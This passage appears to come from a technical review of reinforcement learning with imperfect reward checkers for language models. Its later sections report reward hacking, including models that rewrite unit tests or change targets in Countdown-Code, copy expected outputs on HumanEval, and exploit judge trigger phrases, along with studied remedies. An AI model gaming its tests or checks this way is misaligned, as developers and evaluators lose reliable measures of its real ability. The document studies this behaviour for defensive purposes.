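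*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) tested the role of the starting model and the prompt more directly. Two versions of OLMo-2 trained on the same answers and the same random rewards, but one changed more than the other. The researchers also replaced the problems with strings of random tokens. After 500 steps, accuracy differed sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a maths problem came before the tokens, and Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. The reward contained no information about correctness in any of these runs, so the difference must come from what the prompt elicits from the model. A developer who sees accuracy rise with a faulty checker therefore needs to compare the result with a run on random rewards before attributing the gain to the checker.

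### Corrections that avoid the normalisation

Cai and colleagues avoid the cancellation by using corrected values directly in the policy update, without normalising them within the group. Their backward correction is the formula above, while their forward correction needs only m. The forward correction multiplies an answer's log-probability gradient by m if the answer passes and by m − 1 if it fails. With m = 0.2, these weights are 0.2 and −0.8. A right answer gets an average weight of 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, while a wrong answer gets 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7. The policy moves away from wrong answers, which has the same average effect as moving it towards right ones.

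The forward weights are the observed reward minus 1 − m. Subtracting a constant baseline doesn't change the average policy-gradient update, so if the error rates are constant, the corrected update points in the same average direction as the uncorrected one. Any benefit must come from other changes, such as using a fixed baseline in place of the group's mean and standard deviation. For example, a group in which every answer fails gives GRPO no learning signal, but the forward correction gives each answer in that group a weight of −0.8.

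Cai and colleagues tested the forward correction with a rule-based checker on four models. The table shows average accuracy on six maths benchmarks. "Appeals" means that a small language model, TinyV, rechecked answers that the checker had rejected.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 20.3% | 45.2% | 12.6% | 25.2% |
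| Rule checker | 31.6% | 50.8% | 15.9% | 41.1% |
| Language-model judge | 27.0% | 49.6% | 8.7% | 29.6% |
| Rule checker with appeals | 30.1% | 51.2% | 14.1% | 39.3% |
| Appeals and forward correction | 33.7% | 53.2% | 17.3% | 43.1% |

The forward correction beat the plain rule checker by 1.4 to 2.4 points. Appeals alone did worse than the rule checker on three of the four models, perhaps because TinyV accepted some wrong answers. The language-model judge did worst on every model and left Llama below its starting accuracy.

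El Mansouri and colleagues use Dr.GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean but doesn't divide by its standard deviation, so the correction keeps its effect. For ordinary GRPO, they divide by an estimate of the standard deviation of the true rewards. They compute this estimate from the variance of the corrected rewards, after subtracting the part caused by random flips.

They trained two small models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, using reward models whose scores they had converted to pass or fail. With Dr.GRPO, the correction raised accuracy by 2.3 to 6.7 points. The largest gain, from 52.5 to 59.2 percent, was for Llama-3.2-1B with a reward model that rejected 39 percent of right answers. On a programming task where the reward model accepted 53 percent of wrong answers, the gains were 1.5 and 0.1 points.

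Two details make these gains harder to interpret. First, under Dr.GRPO, the correction multiplies every advantage by 1/(1 − f − m). Lowering the KL weight and raising the learning rate would have exactly the same effect, and *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* also describes the correction of Cai and colleagues as effectively a change in learning rate. Second, the experiments included GRPO runs that used corrected rewards but divided by their standard deviation. By the paper's own argument, these runs should match uncorrected ones, but they scored 3.7 points lower with one reward model and 0.8 points higher with the other. Chance differences between runs may therefore be as large as most of the reported gains.

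### Estimating the error rates

Cai and colleagues estimate m during training. Suppose the rule checker accepts 400 of 1,000 answers. TinyV rechecks a random tenth of the 600 rejected answers and accepts 10 of those 60, which suggests that the rule checker wrongly rejected about 100. If all 400 accepted answers are right, 500 answers are right in total, and m is about 100/500 = 0.2. A moving average smooths this estimate from step to step.

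El Mansouri and colleagues measure both rates once, before training. They set aside 20 percent of the problems, corrupt half of the correct answers by changing numbers, and count the reward model's mistakes. With about 750 right and 750 wrong answers, their theory bounds the relative error in 1 − f − m at roughly 18 to 24 percent, with 95 percent confidence. This bound covers only sampling error. The error in f will be larger if correct solutions with altered numbers are easier or harder to spot than the mistakes the policy would make, which they may be.

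A wrong estimate affects the two corrections differently. If f is 0.1 and m is 0.2 but the developer believes that m is 0.3, the backward correction divides by 0.6 instead of 0.7. Right answers then score 1.17 more than wrong ones on average, instead of 1. Training still favours right answers, but the update and its noise are too large. If the estimates added up to more than 1, the denominator would be negative and training would favour wrong answers. In the forward correction, a wrong m only shifts the baseline. Cai and colleagues' experiments fit this account, since the backward correction held up when they underestimated the noise but got worse when they overestimated it, while the forward correction hardly changed.

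Error rates can also change as the policy improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that, working without a reference answer, caught 68 percent of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17 percent of a strong model's. An error rate estimated before training would be far too low by the end.

Cai and colleagues also tried errors that varied with the format of the answer. The checker rejected 5 percent of right answers in a standard format and 45 percent in others, such as decimals, and accepted 20 percent of wrong answers. Training without correction lowered average accuracy from 20.3 to 17.6 percent, while the two corrections raised it to 31.2 and 31.9 percent. The simple formula doesn't predict the decline, because f + m never exceeded 0.65. The researchers chose which answers to misjudge by hashing their text, so the same text always got the same verdict, but the errors on similar texts shared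 no pattern that a policy could learn to exploit.

### When one kind of wrong answer passes most often

A policy can exploit the checker if some recognisable kind of wrong answer passes more often than right answers do. Suppose right answers pass 80 percent of the time, wrong answers with a persuasive opening phrase pass 95 percent of the time, and other wrong answers pass 5 percent of the time. At first, 30 percent of the model's answers are right and only 1 percent are wrong answers with the persuasive opening. The checker then accepts 6 percent of all wrong answers and rejects 20 percent of right ones, so f + m is 0.26, which looks harmless.

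The table shows the best policy under KL penalties of decreasing weight β, calculated from these made-up rates.

| Policy | Right | Persuasive but wrong | Other wrong | Share that passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30% | 1% | 69% | 28% |
| β = 0.1 | 87% | 13% | 0.1% | 82% |
| β = 0.05 | 60% | 40% | about 0% | 86% |
| β = 0.02 | 2% | 98% | about 0% | 95% |

As in the earlier three-response example, accuracy first rises and then collapses while the proxy reward keeps growing. By then nearly every wrong answer is persuasive, so f is 0.95 and f + m is 1.15. Correcting with the original rates doesn't help. It changes the average reward from 0.95 to 1.20 for persuasive wrong answers and from 0.80 to 1.00 for correct ones, so the wrong answers still earn more.

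In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira and colleagues trained two models on sums of decimal numbers, using a checker that was exact except for one deliberate flaw. Random errors at rates of 20 and 50 percent mostly delayed learning. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3 percent. When the word was "python", accuracy ended at 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent under an exact checker.

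The difference came from what the model did along with the word. With "Certainly", it still worked through the sum and usually got it right. With "python", it wrote code that it couldn't run and made up the output. Egashira and colleagues measure this with the conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that answers containing the trigger would get under an exact checker. Common triggers led to collapse when their conditional advantage was negative and to a plateau when it was positive. Rare triggers with a negative conditional advantage tended to fade before the model could exploit them, so an error like the one in the table may do no harm if the model seldom produces the trigger.

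An error rate measured before training predicts these outcomes poorly. In one run, the checker accepted answers slightly above or below the correct number. In another, it accepted near misses on only one side, which halved the range of accepted errors and lowered the initial false positive rate. The second run ended worse, probably because the reward pushed every estimate in the same direction.

Systematic false negatives are less dangerous, because the model can learn to avoid them. When the checker rejected every answer written in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo inserted repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both models then improved at the task.

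Using an exact checker for some of the steps also helped. Using it for a tenth of the steps turned plateaus into delays, but preventing a collapse required using it for half of them. Even then, the model usually kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

### Flaws in real checkers

Language-model judges have exploitable flaws of this kind. Gupta and Joshi report that a policy trained against a judge that responded to opening phrases wrote "Thought Process:" as its output in 94 percent of cases. With another judge, five of ten runs on MATH collapsed, mostly into empty answers. Fine-tuning that judge on tricks found by a search prevented the collapses, but a new search found more tricks.

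Incomplete unit tests seem to be less risky. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained three families of models on programming tasks whose tests were naturally too lenient. The share of reward that went to false positives did not grow in any of them, as the formula predicts when f + m is below 1. But in one run, close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, mostly on tasks where inspecting the tests could have predicted it. This pattern is not visible in an average over all tasks. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of lenient tests in which repairing the 18 worst sets removed about half of the false positives.

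Developers can search for such flaws before training by running a second, stricter checker on the same answers. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) flags answers that the ordinary checker accepts and the strict one rejects. It also tracks the average reward minus the share of answers that pass the strict check, which estimates the proxy-true gap by using the strict check as a stand-in for the truth. A finding of no false positives applies only to the answers checked.

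### Errors in the answer key

A perfectly reliable checker still gives wrong rewards if the stored solution is wrong. On such a problem every right answer fails, so m is 1. If any wrong answers match the faulty solution, f + m exceeds 1 and training favours those answers, even if most other problems in the dataset have correct solutions.

Shao and colleagues found that training only on incorrect solutions came within 5 percent of the accuracy reached with correct ones. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, rechecked the dataset and found that at least 16 percent of the supposedly incorrect solutions were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the original check had missed equivalent expressions. After removing these solutions, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining 12,769 problems. Its accuracy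 on MATH-500 was 9 points lower than with correct solutions, and no better than when the reward only checked that the answer was in the required box.

The incorrect solutions came from the model's own mistakes, so training rewarded errors it was already inclined to make. When half of the solutions were wrong, five modified algorithms, including the forward correction, did no better than ordinary GRPO. The forward correction uses a single value of m for the whole dataset, but here m is near 0 for half of the problems and 1 for the others. Zhu and Kang also corrected a sample of 600 human-written database queries, 62 percent of which contained errors. Models trained on the original sample were 5 to 12 percent less accurate than models trained on the corrected one. These results don't contradict those of Lv and colleagues, whose random flips were unrelated to the model's own mistakes.

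### Separate proxy and true checks in Countdown-Code

A policy can cause false positives most directly by editing its own checker. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a task in which the model must combine a few numbers into an expression that equals a target, using each number once. The model works with two files, one for the problem and its solution and one for the test. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes after the model's edits. The true reward, which the model never trains on, is 1 if the expression solves the original problem. The model can therefore cheat by rewriting the test to always pass or by changing the target to a number it can reach.

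Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight instruction-tuned models with reinforcement learning alone. Only two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to cheat, while the others got better at the actual task. For the other six, they then added supervised training on about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini before reinforcement learning. They had kept only solutions that passed the test, but about 1.2 percent of these were cheats, because o4-mini sometimes cheated when it found no answer.

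This small share was enough to make some models cheat often. All six hardly ever cheated at the start of reinforcement learning, but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B went on to cheat in 80 to 90 percent of attempts at their peak. Llama-3.1-8B never took up cheating, and the smaller Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20 percent. In a further experiment with 2,000 examples, three small models began cheating earlier when 10 or 20 percent of the examples were cheats than when 5 percent were.

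The examples also influenced how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had been shown o4-mini's cheats, almost always rewrote the test, while Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had developed its own method, always changed the target. Some of the cheating carried over to HumanEval, a standard programming benchmark. Among Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated, for example by copying the expected outputs, rose from 4 to 41 percent after training on Countdown-Code.

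Khalifa and colleagues then compared remedies on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the most susceptible model. All of them kept cheating below 20 percent, but they differed in how well the model still did the task:

- A prompt that forbade changing the tests worked quickly but damaged performance. The stricter of two wordings drove the true reward to zero, and the milder one left it near 0.4.
- Inoculation prompting tells the model to exploit the loophole during training and drops this instruction afterwards. It nearly eliminated cheating at test time, but the true reward fell early in training and recovered only partly.
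- A penalty reduced the reward for a detected cheat from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25. The true reward recovered and kept rising, and larger penalties suppressed cheating more effectively.
- Removing the cheats from the supervised examples kept cheating near zero throughout and led to the highest true reward, about 0.78.

The mildest penalty worked, which is surprising because a cheat that earns 0.75 still has a higher expected reward than an honest attempt with less than a 75 percent chance of success. Cheating may have lost its advantage because the model could solve enough of the problems honestly. On HumanEval, penalties reduced the share of cheating solutions from 38 to 15 percent.

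Filtering requires an exact check of the supervised examples, but only once. It can't help with models like Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct that discover cheating during reinforcement learning. The penalty requires checking every attempt during training for cheating, which is easy here because every cheat involves editing a file in a forbidden way. In tasks where cheating leaves no such trace, the penalty would depend on another checker with errors of its own.

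### Cheating in the evaluation of a current system

How evaluators score cheating can also change the measured ability of a finished system. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published two estimates of the length of task at which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeds half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would take. The estimate is 11.3 hours if successful cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. METR calls neither figure robust. The gap between them arose in evaluation, so it doesn't show how often the model's training rewarded cheating.
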